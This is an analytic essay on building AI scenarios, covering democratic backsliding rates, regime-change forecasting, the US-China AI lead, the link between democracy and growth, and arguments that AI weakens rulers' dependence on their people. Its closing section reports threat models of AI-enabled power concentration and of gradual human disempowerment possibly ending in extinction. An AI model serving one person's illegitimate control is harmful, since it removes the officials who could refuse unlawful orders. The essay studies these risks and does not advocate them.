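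Only a few countries develop the most advanced AI systems, so none of these averages quite suits an AI scenario. Weighting countries by the size of their economies comes closest, but a scenario builder would do better to track each leading country separately.

The most important of them is the United States. Nord and colleagues reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy, though it could still be a liberal one within the margin of error. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.18 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in US data going back to 1789. The steepest drop was in the legislature's checks on the president, from 0.86 to 0.61. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall on the index since 2000, five after military coups and one after a president seized extra powers.

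The scores can lag behind events, which matters if a scenario lasts only a few years. V-Dem's experts judge the quality of elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 election, which they considered free and fair. Their next assessment will cover the midterm elections of November 2026. Episodes can take even longer to appear in the data. Croatia is first listed as a declining democracy in the 2026 edition, with a start date of 2012. A slow decline that began in the first year of an AI scenario might not be identified as an episode until long after the scenario had ended.

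### Whether experts exaggerate the decline

Experts who keep reading that democracy is in crisis may rate countries lower as a result. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, therefore looked at indicators that require less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that expert ratings may differ from these indicators because the experts are biased, or because leaders have turned to subtler methods that the indicators miss. They accept that the world could be backsliding in ways that only expert judgement can detect, but think the existing evidence does not justify saying so.

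The choice of how to define democracy explains part of the result. According to *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, Little and Meng start from a fairly minimal definition, centred on elections that can remove a government, and then add executive constraints, free media and rights. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply on behalf of Freedom House, attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators. Freedom House had recorded 17 years of gradual decline using a wider range than election results and lethal attacks on journalists. The objection has some force, because a government can control the press without killing journalists if its allies buy up the independent newspapers.

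V-Dem's researchers tested whether their experts had become more pessimistic in recent years and found no evidence of it. They also dispute that the other indicators are objective. Someone counting murdered journalists, for example, has to decide which of them died because of their work.

Surveys of American experts give mixed evidence on whether experts are too pessimistic about democracy. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that people who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts. But comparing experts with one another can't reveal a pessimism shared by the whole profession. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that runs such surveys, did find pessimism when it checked predictions against events. According to its paper *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, experts gave 69 possible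 negative events a higher probability than the rate at which such events occurred. The forecasts were remarkably accurate once the group had averaged them and corrected for the pessimism. Excessive pessimism about the future doesn't prove that experts misjudge the present, but it is a good reason to adjust their estimates downwards when asking them how likely democratic decline is in an AI scenario.

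*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* takes a middle position. It uses observable indicators to estimate what the subjective scores should be, and finds at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. Freedom House's scores fit the recent observable indicators particularly badly.

Treisman shows how much the choice of index matters. Polity, a project that rates countries' political institutions from −10 to +10, classed 61% of countries as democracies in 2018, a record high. Freedom House, by contrast, rated 42% of countries as free in 2020, down from 47% in 2007.

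Much of this dispute concerns the average country, but people who build AI scenarios mostly care about a few countries. For a single country, they can examine the laws, dismissals and court orders behind its score. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends records of such events for showing how erosion and resistance happen in practice, but warns that they are hard to combine when comparing countries.

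AI could make both simple indicators and expert ratings less reliable. Better surveillance might stop an opposition movement before it produces any election result or violence that can be counted, so the simple indicators would not change. Experts who expect AI to harm democracy might lower a country's rating before any harm had occurred. If a scenario's conclusion holds under one index but not another, the scenario's builder should say which index the conclusion depends on.

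### Forecasting a fall in regime class

The V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will fall at least one step on the four-class scale within two years. This includes falls from liberal to electoral democracy and from electoral to closed autocracy.

The inputs are more than 400 variables for each country and year since 1970, including V-Dem's ratings, income, population, coups, armed conflicts, and which ethnic groups have access to power. The models use values from the year before the forecast window. The training data contain more than 7,000 combinations of country and year, but only a small minority include a fall.

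Three statistical models process the data. The first is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a variable and each b is its weight. With hundreds of variables and few falls, an ordinary regression would fit many accidental patterns, so this version penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The second model, a random forest, averages many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The third builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. V-Forecast's final estimate is the unweighted average of the three probabilities.

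To imitate real forecasting, the team tested the method only on outcomes that were not in the training data. It first trained the models on data up to 2009 and used data from 2010 to forecast 2011 and 2012. It then added a year to the training data and repeated the process.

The combined forecast had an AUC-ROC of 0.85. This means that, given a random case in which a country fell and a random one in which a country did not, there is an 85% chance that the forecast rated the first as riskier. Guessing would score 0.50. The forecast's AUC-PR was 0.45, against about 0.04 for a forecast that gives every country the same risk. AUC-PR is roughly the average share of warnings that prove correct as the forecaster lowers the alarm threshold to catch more of the real cases. The combined forecast therefore does much better than guessing but still raises many false alarms.

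Both measures test only whether riskier countries rank above safer ones. Doubling or halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged, so the measures can't show whether countries with a forecast risk of 20% suffer a fall about 20% of the time. A scenario builder who wants to use the probability itself would also need a test of this, or a Brier score.

The V-Dem Institute warns that the models are too complex to show which variables drive a forecast. This makes them hard to adapt to AI scenarios. A scenario builder cannot estimate how surveillance affects democracy by raising a surveillance variable, because the models learn associations, not causes. The published forecasts also end in 2023, and extending them to 2040 would require projecting the inputs.

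*Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes a newer approach that produces monthly forecasts from data on more than 2,000 regime changes over more than 230 years. It models four kinds of breakdown separately: coups, self-coups (in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers), popular uprisings, and liberalisation guided by the rulers. Modelling them separately would help with AI scenarios, because a technology that makes an uprising harder might make a self-coup easier.

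### From an annual rate to a scenario

Suppose that a country has the same chance h of changing its regime in every year. The chance that it gets through one year unchanged is 1 − h, and the chance that it gets through T years unchanged is (1 − h)^T. The chance of a change at some point within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

With invented rates of 1% and 5% a year, the cumulative probability over 20 years is 18.2% and 64.2%, respectively. Over three years, it is 3.0% and 14.3%.

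*How democracies prevail* records 4,374 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1900 to 2019 in which a democracy was not already declining. Episodes of decline began in 96 of them, an observed rate of about 2.2% a year. The rate was roughly 2% before 1993 and 3% afterwards.

Of those episodes, 84 had ended by 2019, and 65 of the 84 led to a democratic breakdown, meaning the country became a closed autocracy or remained an electoral autocracy for at least one election or five years. Dividing the 65 breakdowns by the total years countries spent as democracies, whether or not they were declining, gives a breakdown rate of about 1.4% a year. This rate is slightly too low if some of the 12 unfinished episodes later ended in breakdown.

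| Annual rate | Over 3 years | Over 7 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 3.0% | 6.8% | 18.2% |
| 1.4% (observed, breakdown of a democracy) | 4.1% | 9.4% | 24.6% |
| 2.2% (observed, start of a decline) | 6.5% | 14.4% | 35.9% |
| 5% (illustration) | 14.3% | 30.2% | 64.2% |

*Varieties of Forecasts*, the working paper behind V-Dem's forecasts, gives another base rate, a roughly 4% chance that a country falls in regime class over any two-year period. That is about 2% a year, or 34% over 20 years. Treating the 4% as an annual rate would wrongly give 56% over 20 years. The figure also includes autocracies that become more closed, so it is not a rate for democracies alone.

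### Why 60 out of 75 is not an annual rate

The "60 of 75" figure in *Global Trends 2040*, which the council misread from its source, covers only democracies that had already begun to decline and leaves out those that stayed healthy. It also doesn't show how long the failures took. If this 80% share were an annual rate, more than 99% of democracies would collapse within three years.

*How democracies prevail* gives a similar figure, 65 of 84 or 77%, though it relies on much the same historical data. Such a figure is properly used as the second step of a calculation, after estimating the chance that a decline begins. A healthy democracy has about a 6.5% chance of beginning to decline within three years. If 77% of such declines end in breakdown, about 5% of healthy democracies would begin a decline in that time that eventually ends in breakdown. Few would break down within the three years,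 because the episodes in the study included more than five years of democracy on average.

A democracy that is already in decline is much more likely to break down. The study counts 516 country-years of democracies in decline. Dividing the 65 breakdowns by those years gives a rate of about 12.6% a year, or about 33% over three years. Regime change is therefore a serious possibility even in a short scenario if the country begins it in decline. This rate can't be extended to 20 years, because most declines end long before that, whether or not democracy breaks down.

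V-Dem dates the current American decline to 2024. But a third would be a poor estimate of the risk that American democracy breaks down within three years, because the 65 breakdowns include coups in poor, newly democratic countries, and American democracy had already survived an earlier decline during Trump's first presidency. In 2021, Treisman estimated the American risk from income and democratic history and found it extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that had failed. He was estimating the risk of a return to autocracy, so the fall to electoral democracy in 2025 does not refute him.

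Part of his reassurance may have weakened, however. *How democracies prevail* finds that higher income is associated with a lower risk that democratic decline begins, but not with democracy's survival once decline has begun. Strong courts and long experience of democracy are associated with both lower risk and survival. If these associations are causal, American wealth offers less protection now than it did before 2024, while the courts matter as much as they did then. The finding on income also counts against any scenario in which an AI boom rescues a democracy that is already declining.

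Nord and colleagues report that 15 of the 28 democracies in their current list of declining countries, or 54%, have already become autocracies. This is not an annual rate, because countries leave the list when their decline stops, and eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined it only in the last two editions. Similarly, of the ten autocracies that began to democratise and are still doing so, seven are now democracies. That 70% is not a guide to China's chance of becoming a democracy, because China has not begun to democratise.

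### What a constant rate leaves out

Democratic breakdowns have clustered, as in the 1930s, and their causes have changed, but using a single value of h treats all democracies as equally fragile in every year. Treisman finds that coups have become much rarer, so elected leaders now account for a larger share of breakdowns. In the data based on Freedom House's classes, which begin in 1972, incumbents caused 76% of breakdowns and coups 23%. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, the shares are 49% and 44%. The observed rates since 1900 therefore include many coups, as does the council's 80%.

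If the rate changes from year to year, the builder can multiply the yearly chances of survival, (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) and so on, and subtract the product from 1. The same method works if AI raises or lowers the rate, a possibility that a later section discusses.

Scenarios about alliances also need to adjust for the number of members. Anthropic's account of the chip supply chain depends on five democracies. If each had an independent 1% chance of breaking down every year, the chance of at least one breakdown would be 14% over three years and 63% over 20. The 1% figure is invented, and it is probably too high for countries this rich. Independence is also doubtful, because *How democracies prevail* links the survival of declining democracies to the level of democracy in neighbouring countries. Even so, the assumption that every member of a coalition will stay democratic for 20 years is stronger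 than it looks.

### Three years or twenty

The length of a scenario about AI depends on how soon its writers think AI will transform politics. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI far surpasses human abilities before the end of 2027. Anthropic's two scenarios are set in 2028, and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios cover about seven years. The National Intelligence Council looked 20 years ahead.

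At the observed rate, a democracy has about a 4% chance of breaking down within three years and a 25% chance within 20. It is therefore reasonable to take each country's regime as given in a three-year scenario, unless the country is already in decline, but not in a 20-year one. If no leading state changes its regime in any of several 20-year scenarios, the set needs an argument for why, such as the wealth of those states or the strength of their courts.

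The timeline also affects how often elections can correct a mistake. Americans vote in one midterm and one presidential election between late 2026 and the end of 2028, but they will elect a president five times over the next 20 years. If the decisive events happen within three years, the winner of a single election may make most of the decisions, even if the country stays fully democratic.

The main reply to short timelines is that AI's political effects depend on its use as well as its invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from getting those products adopted. Adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws adapt, and it is especially slow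 where errors are dangerous. A model that could do a judge's work would not change the courts until governments had rewritten their procedures and decided who answers for mistakes.

If they are right, a 20-year political scenario remains usable. There would be time for several elections, for ageing and debt to matter, and for a democracy to decline and recover. Historical rates would also be a better guide, because AI would affect politics through existing institutions. A short timeline leaves less time for political change, and the historical rate is itself in doubt because no past regime change took place alongside advanced AI. For three years to carry the same risk as 20 years at 1% a year, AI would have to raise the annual rate to about 6.5%.

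Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint article with several members of the *AI 2027* team. The two sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagree mostly about whether that will happen. A scenario builder can use both timelines without settling this. Giving equal weight to three years and 20 years yields about a 14% chance that a typical democracy breaks down before AI transforms politics, the average of 4.1% for three years and 24.6% for 20.

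The argument about adoption is weakest for political uses that need few adopters. A ruler who wants to monitor opponents, for example, needs only one willing agency with access to the data. Elected governments might therefore face new methods of repression or manipulation years before AI had much effect on productivity. In that case, a scenario builder would need two dates for the same country, an early one for politics and a later one for the economy.

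## Testing whether open societies lead in AI

The idea that open societies innovate better and therefore lead is the one AI scenario builders can most easily borrow from general foresight. The National Intelligence Council's renaissance scenario depends on it, and some AI scenarios also put democracies ahead, though without arguing that openness is the reason. The idea combines several claims: that free countries attract and keep talented researchers, that democracy raises incomes, that higher incomes restore trust in government, and that other countries imitate the leader's political system. There is evidence for some of these claims, but little of it concerns AI.

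### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index suggests a much smaller gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

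The results differ partly because a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from the same month, scored 144.6, about 5% less. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April 2025, seven and a half months earlier. The scale also has no natural zero, so the percentage means little.

Even a lag in months depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals and that two models rarely have the same score. Matching the trailing model with the next frontier model above it therefore understates the lag, and matching it with the next one below overstates it. An analyst can instead compare smooth trend lines, which scaling01 prefers.

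The choice of tests also affects the measured gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models in April 2026. DeepSeek V4 looked roughly equal on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but did worse on some tests of reasoning and multi-step tasks from a suite CAISI had fixed in advance. CAISI put the overall lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. As an American agency, CAISI has a stake in the answer, but fixing the tests in advance left it less room to pick favourable ones.

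The gap looks wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A scenario in which cyberattacks decide the outcome should therefore not use a general index to set the starting gap.

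The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones compares models by how they are released, regardless of country. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Both countries have models of each kind. OpenAI, an American company, has published an open-weight model, while Alibaba, a Chinese company, offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service. If the leading American company released the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would disappear, but Chinese models would be as far behind American ones as before.

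### Two countries and too many explanations

Even a firmly established American lead would not show that openness caused it. Suppose that the lead L depends on how the United States differs from China in openness (O), market size (M), access to chips (C) and how early its companies started (S):

L = aΔO + bΔM + cΔC + dΔS

Each Δ is the American value minus the Chinese one, and a, b, c and d are unknown weights. Comparing two countries gives one equation with four unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of weights fit equally well. For example, setting b, c and d to zero credits openness with the whole lead, while setting a, b and d to zero credits chips. Testing more models from the same two countries makes the estimate of L more precise but does not help determine the individual weights.

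Private investment in AI is also hard to attribute to a country's political system. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the AI Index's figure of $285.9 billion for the United States. Investors may choose the United States because its courts protect them, which would be an effect of its political system, or because its capital markets are large.

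Export controls also complicate the test, because the American decision to withhold chips may depend on China's regime. The United States might sell chips freely to a democratic China, or it might restrict any strong rival. In the first case, autocracy does slow Chinese AI, but through foreign distrust rather than a lack of free inquiry at home.

Changes over time provide a little evidence. V-Dem classified China as a closed autocracy throughout the period in which its lag behind the United States ranged from four to 14 months, so something other than a change in regime class must have caused the variation. V-Dem downgraded the United States to an electoral democracy for 2025, so if openness affects AI research quickly, the American lead should now shrink. But universities and laboratories may take many years to decline, so an unchanged lead in 2026 would be weak evidence that openness doesn't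 matter.

France, a third country to compare, is a democracy, but its company Mistral scored 134.9 in Epoch's table with Medium 3 in May 2025, while a model from China's Alibaba from the previous month scored 139.4. The margins of error overlap slightly. Democracy is not sufficient for leading in AI. Whether it is necessary remains unknown while so few countries have the money and chips to compete.

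A comparison of two models fits the view that Chinese engineers lack chips more than ideas. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, by Epoch's estimate, and scored 139.3. Grok 3, which the American company xAI released within a few months of it, took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶, almost 90 times as many, and scored 138.7. A single pair is weak evidence, because companies differ in efficiency and can learn from their rivals' models, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that censorship has left Chinese engineers unable to innovate.

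### Innovation under repression

In the renaissance scenario, repression drives Chinese scientists abroad. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China together employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and have 90% of its computing power. The first figure describes where researchers work but doesn't show whether they are leaving China. Testing the scenario would take yearly counts of leading researchers moving into and out of China, and some knowledge of their motives, since someone who leaves Beijing for San Francisco may want free speech, a higher salary or more chips.

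Some autocracies have clearly produced frontier research. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) mention Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry. They argue that both regimes supported the technology because it gave them power. If so, repression may do the least damage in the fields that rulers value most, and AI is likely to be one of them.

Some writers expect AI to favour autocracies because of their central direction and access to citizens' data. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee has called data the new oil and China the new OPEC (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022, *Spirals of Delusion*). The same police records can train surveillance systems and commercial products, so repression might aid innovation.

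*AI-tocracy* tests this idea on facial recognition in China. Beraja and colleagues combined records of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, about three million government contracts, and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They used these data to test whether AI affects political control and whether political control affects AI.

Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When local unrest rose by one standard deviation, facial-recognition purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Other local changes could have caused both, so the team also used chance variation in the weather. Storms can make a local protest more or less likely when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but they give the police no obvious separate reason to buy software. This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

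The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually favours unrest led to less of it in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

The firms also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. The chance that the firm began exporting tripled. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts were harmed.

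This is good evidence that repression and AI development can support each other, but it shows little about frontier AI. The study counts new products and acknowledges that most are small inventions rather than breakthroughs. It also says that Chinese AI innovation does not come mainly from repression. Facial recognition needs images of faces, and police forces have plenty of those, while language models learn mostly from text and code that companies in democracies can also obtain.

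The study also compares Chinese firms with one another, so it cannot show whether the same firms would have done better in a democratic China. The mechanism does not strictly require autocracy, since American military research funding helped create the internet. A scenario builder can use the result to reject the claim that repression always stifles AI, but not to argue that autocracies will lead.

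### What democracy does for income

The link between democracy and growth has the best evidence. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. It estimates that 25 years after becoming a democracy, a country has about 20% higher income per person than it would have had otherwise.

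A simple comparison would mislead, because countries tend to democratise after an economic slump. Income may then recover for reasons that have nothing to do with elections. The main model therefore takes account of each country's recent past:

y(c,t) = βD(c,t) + γ₁y(c,t−1) + … + γₚy(c,t−p) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

Here y is the logarithm of income per person in country c and year t, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The γ terms account for earlier income, α for lasting features of the country, and δ for worldwide changes in that year, while ε is the remaining error. Because higher income this year also raises income in later years, a small β builds up to a long-run effect of β / (1 − γ₁ − … − γₚ).

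Acemoglu and colleagues checked the result in two other ways. They gave more weight to non-democracies whose recent income resembled that of the countries about to democratise, and found an effect of 20–25%. They also used regional waves of regime change to predict which countries would become democratic, and found an effect of about 25%.

Eberhardt, the main critic, accepts the direction of the effect but not its size. His *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* lets the effect differ between countries and finds an average of 10%. His earlier comment, also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, showed that the original result was sensitive to dropping a small number of observations. He doubts the assumptions that democracy has the same effect everywhere and that worldwide shocks affect all countries equally.

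Either effect is too small and slow to decide a short AI race. An effect of 20% over 25 years adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, and one of 10% adds about 0.4. Over three years, the larger effect would make a new democracy roughly 2% richer than it would otherwise be.

The comparison also doesn't fit the United States and China, because it measures what happens when a country becomes a democracy, and the typical electoral democracy in the sample is closer to Indonesia or Nepal than to a technological leader. Acemoglu and colleagues are less certain about the causes, but they point to investment, economic reform, schooling, health and reduced unrest. These help a country catch up but do not directly produce breakthroughs. Schooling and health also raise output by making workers more productive, so they would matter less if AI did most of the work.

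### From growth to trust and imitation

There is much less evidence that growth restores trust. Acemoglu and colleagues find that democracy appears to reduce riots and revolts, but people can distrust their government without rioting, and the finding concerns democratisation rather than growth. As the previous section noted, higher income is not associated with survival among democracies that have begun to decline.

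The council itself warns that uneven gains could also feed discontent. Caixin Global lists productivity gains of 14% to 50% and a 20% fall in some entry-level jobs among the AI Index's findings. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects and prevent social cohesion from deteriorating, which suggests that growth alone would not preserve it.

The last claim, that other countries adopt the leader's political system, does not fit the pattern of past transitions well. Regime changes have come in regional waves, some towards democracy and some towards autocracy. Acemoglu and colleagues found that waves among countries with a shared region and political history predict a country's regime better than the regimes of its nearest neighbours do. In the renaissance scenario, Brazil, Indonesia, India and Nigeria all become full democracies, though they are in four different regions and have very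 different histories.

Countries can use a technology without copying the government of the country that invented it. Open-weight models make this especially easy, because a ministry in Nigeria can download a Chinese or American model and run it on its own computers. A supplier country can still gain influence if customers depend on its chips, updates or cloud services, but it could use that influence to win mining rights or UN votes rather than to promote its form of government.

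### What autocrats learn from AI

Farrell and colleagues argue that AI can undermine an autocracy by confirming the regime's own beliefs, so better AI does not necessarily make a country stronger. Citizens who fear punishment hide what they think, and a system trained on their behaviour misclassifies silence as consent. The ruler then acts on a false picture, with no free press or competitive election to correct it. The argument dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, but it concerns the quality of the data, which a more capable model does not automatically improve.

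*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses a theoretical model to explain how rulers become misinformed even without AI. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer now but makes the consequences of losing power later worse. The dictator therefore values loyalty over competence when choosing subordinates, which makes serious errors more likely. An AI adviser of the kind imagined in RAND's Authoritarian Advantage would not help if these subordinates controlled the information it received.

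*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials corrupt such data. During the pandemic, China used colour-coded health apps to decide who could travel. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. A ruler who read the codes as health data would have wrongly concluded that there was an outbreak.

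They also think that searching a whole population for dissidents will always produce too many false alarms. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more real threats.

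Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can solve this. The arithmetic alone doesn't support that, because the number of false alarms depends on the error rate. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, about half of those flagged would be real threats. Their better argument is that people change their behaviour to avoid detection, which may keep the error rate high. Even then, some regimes will accept thousands of wrongful arrests.

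They agree that AI helps autocrats identify people the authorities already know, which is what facial recognition mostly does. Their argument is therefore compatible with the results of *AI-tocracy*. Police can get better at breaking up local protests while the leadership gets worse at judging how discontented the country is.

Democracies have information problems too. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI can make institutions understand and respond to the public less accurately. A parliament that receives a million AI-written letters may not be able to tell what its voters want. Elections still give it one signal that is hard to fake, as long as the votes are counted honestly.

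These arguments are about how well a government rules with AI, and only indirectly about who builds the best systems. A misinformed autocracy could still have excellent AI companies, unless its leaders directed money and chips to the wrong projects.

### What a scenario may assume

A scenario builder can assume a link holds in every scenario if studies have measured the same effect in comparable countries over a similar number of years. Other links should hold in some scenarios and fail in others.

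| Claim | Treatment | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States starts several months ahead of China | Assume | Chinese models come first in two successive rounds of tests that an evaluator fixed in advance |
| Openness is the main cause of the lead | Vary | Chinese developers obtain comparable chips and capital: if they still lag, openness gains support; if they catch up without political reform, it loses support |
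| Becoming a democracy raises income by 10–20% over 25 years | Assume in a 20-year scenario, ignore in a three-year one | The effect disappears in countries where AI has replaced much of the workforce |
| Growth from AI restores trust in government | Vary | Trust rises, or fails to rise, across several democracies with large gains from AI, including among people who lost jobs |
| Other countries adopt the leader's political system | Vary, with no adoption as the starting point | Countries that rely on American AI democratise more often than similar countries that rely on Chinese AI |
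| AI misinforms autocrats | Vary | Heavily monitored autocracies foresee unrest and policy failures better than they did before |

The second row matters most for a set of scenarios in which a democracy leads. The scenario builder needs one version in which the lead comes from openness and another in which it comes from chips and capital. If China then obtains enough chips, through smuggling, domestic production or a change in American policy, it should remain behind in the first version and catch up in the second.

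## Testing whether rulers still depend on their people

In the council's Tragedy and Mobilization scenario, the Chinese Communist Party joins a European aid effort partly to calm its own cities. In many political scenarios, people similarly grow angry and their government gives way. This rests on the assumption that governments need their people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so discontent limits what rulers can do. Advanced AI could take over much of that work. It could also undermine the related assumptions that states are the most important actors and that every regime is eventually replaced by another.

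### Dependence in Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council expects governments to keep their legitimacy if they deliver security and prosperity, and to inspire competitors if they don't. It thinks the central tension in China is whether the Communist Party can keep control by providing growth, public health and safety while repressing dissent. By its count, the Chinese middle class grew from 3.1% of the population in 2000 to 52.1% in 2018, or about 686 million people. It calls them "largely quiescent now" but thinks an economic slowdown could change that.

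The party cares about these people because it needs their work and taxes and fears unrest. If AI replaced office workers, the party would need them much less but would still fear unrest, at least until the police could contain crowds with far fewer officers. The National Intelligence Council notes that at least 74 countries had adopted AI-enabled surveillance by 2018, supplied by both Chinese and Western companies. But its scenarios do not account for how this surveillance could affect unrest, and crowds can still frighten governments in 2040.

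A scenario assumes that rulers still depend on their people if it has them make concessions just because people are discontented. Readers can test this assumption by asking what the discontented people could withhold or destroy, and whether the rulers could get it elsewhere.

### Revolt, concessions and resource income

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson present a well-known formal model of why rulers make concessions. A rich elite rules over a poorer majority that can sometimes threaten revolt, for example during a slump. The elite can use force or promise to share more of its income. The promise is not very credible, because the elite can break it once the threat has passed. Giving the majority the vote is more credible, because voters can then set taxes and spending in later years too. In this theory, elites accept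 democracy when repression would leave them worse off than democracy would and people no longer believe promises of smaller concessions.

In the simplest version, the elite receives a share θ of national income, and a revolt always succeeds but destroys a share μ of that income. The majority receives 1 − θ without a revolt and 1 − μ after one, so it gains from a revolt if θ > μ.

AI could make revolt more tempting and also less likely to succeed. If income moves from wages to the owners of AI, θ rises and the majority has more to gain. Surveillance and armed drones lower the chance of success, which the simplest version leaves out. Suppose that a revolt succeeds with probability p and that people who fail end up with nothing. It then pays if

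p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

With invented values of θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.3, the majority needs at least a 57% chance of success. If AI raises θ to 0.9, a 14% chance is enough. Better policing therefore makes rulers safer only if it lowers the chance of success, p, by more than growing inequality lowers the chance the majority needs.

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, so it needs its citizens less. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the state can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

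But resource income does not lead every ruler to neglect the population. *Defining the Intelligence Curse*, the central chapter of an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers, and both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's sultan did not need taxpayers because he had oil income, but he still faced a credible threat of revolt, and Eibl and Hertog attribute the country's welfare state to that threat.

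Political scientists also dispute whether resources harm democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found no general tendency for growing reliance on oil and minerals to make them more autocratic. Oil may be common in places that were autocratic for other reasons. The same doubt applies to arguments about AI that start from the rentier state.

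### The argument that AI weakens dependence

Drago and Laine argue that once AI does most jobs, a government will earn little by educating people or keeping them healthy, because its revenue will come from AI companies. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to end up with poorer citizens and worse government. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for the schools.

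Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people control governments and markets explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also influence them implicitly, because neither the state nor the economy can run without people. They think this implicit influence may matter more than voting, and that it is hard to notice because it has never been absent. It would disappear if companies and ministries kept replacing people with cheaper and better machines, even if nobody plotted against the public.

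The analyst Tom Davidson is more concerned with obedience. In his ECPS interview, he points out that a president who orders illegal surveillance needs officials to carry it out, and they can question, delay or refuse the order. AI systems could be built to obey every instruction, which would let one person command a whole bureaucracy or army.

Taken together, these writers rely on five premises:

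1. Rulers serve their people largely because they need their work, taxes and obedience, or fear a revolt.
2. Advanced AI will be able to do most of this work, including that of officials and soldiers, at a lower cost.
3. The income from AI will go mainly to a few companies and owners, and governments will be able to live on taxes from them.
4. Competition will push companies and states to replace people even if their leaders would rather not.
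5. Elections, courts and property rights will not protect people for long once rulers no longer depend on them.

The conclusion is that rulers will have much less reason to serve their people, in democracies as well as autocracies. Kulveit and colleagues argue further that humanity's loss of influence could become global and permanent, and might end in extinction. This stronger claim needs the additional premise that no country can keep its people in charge and still compete with the others.

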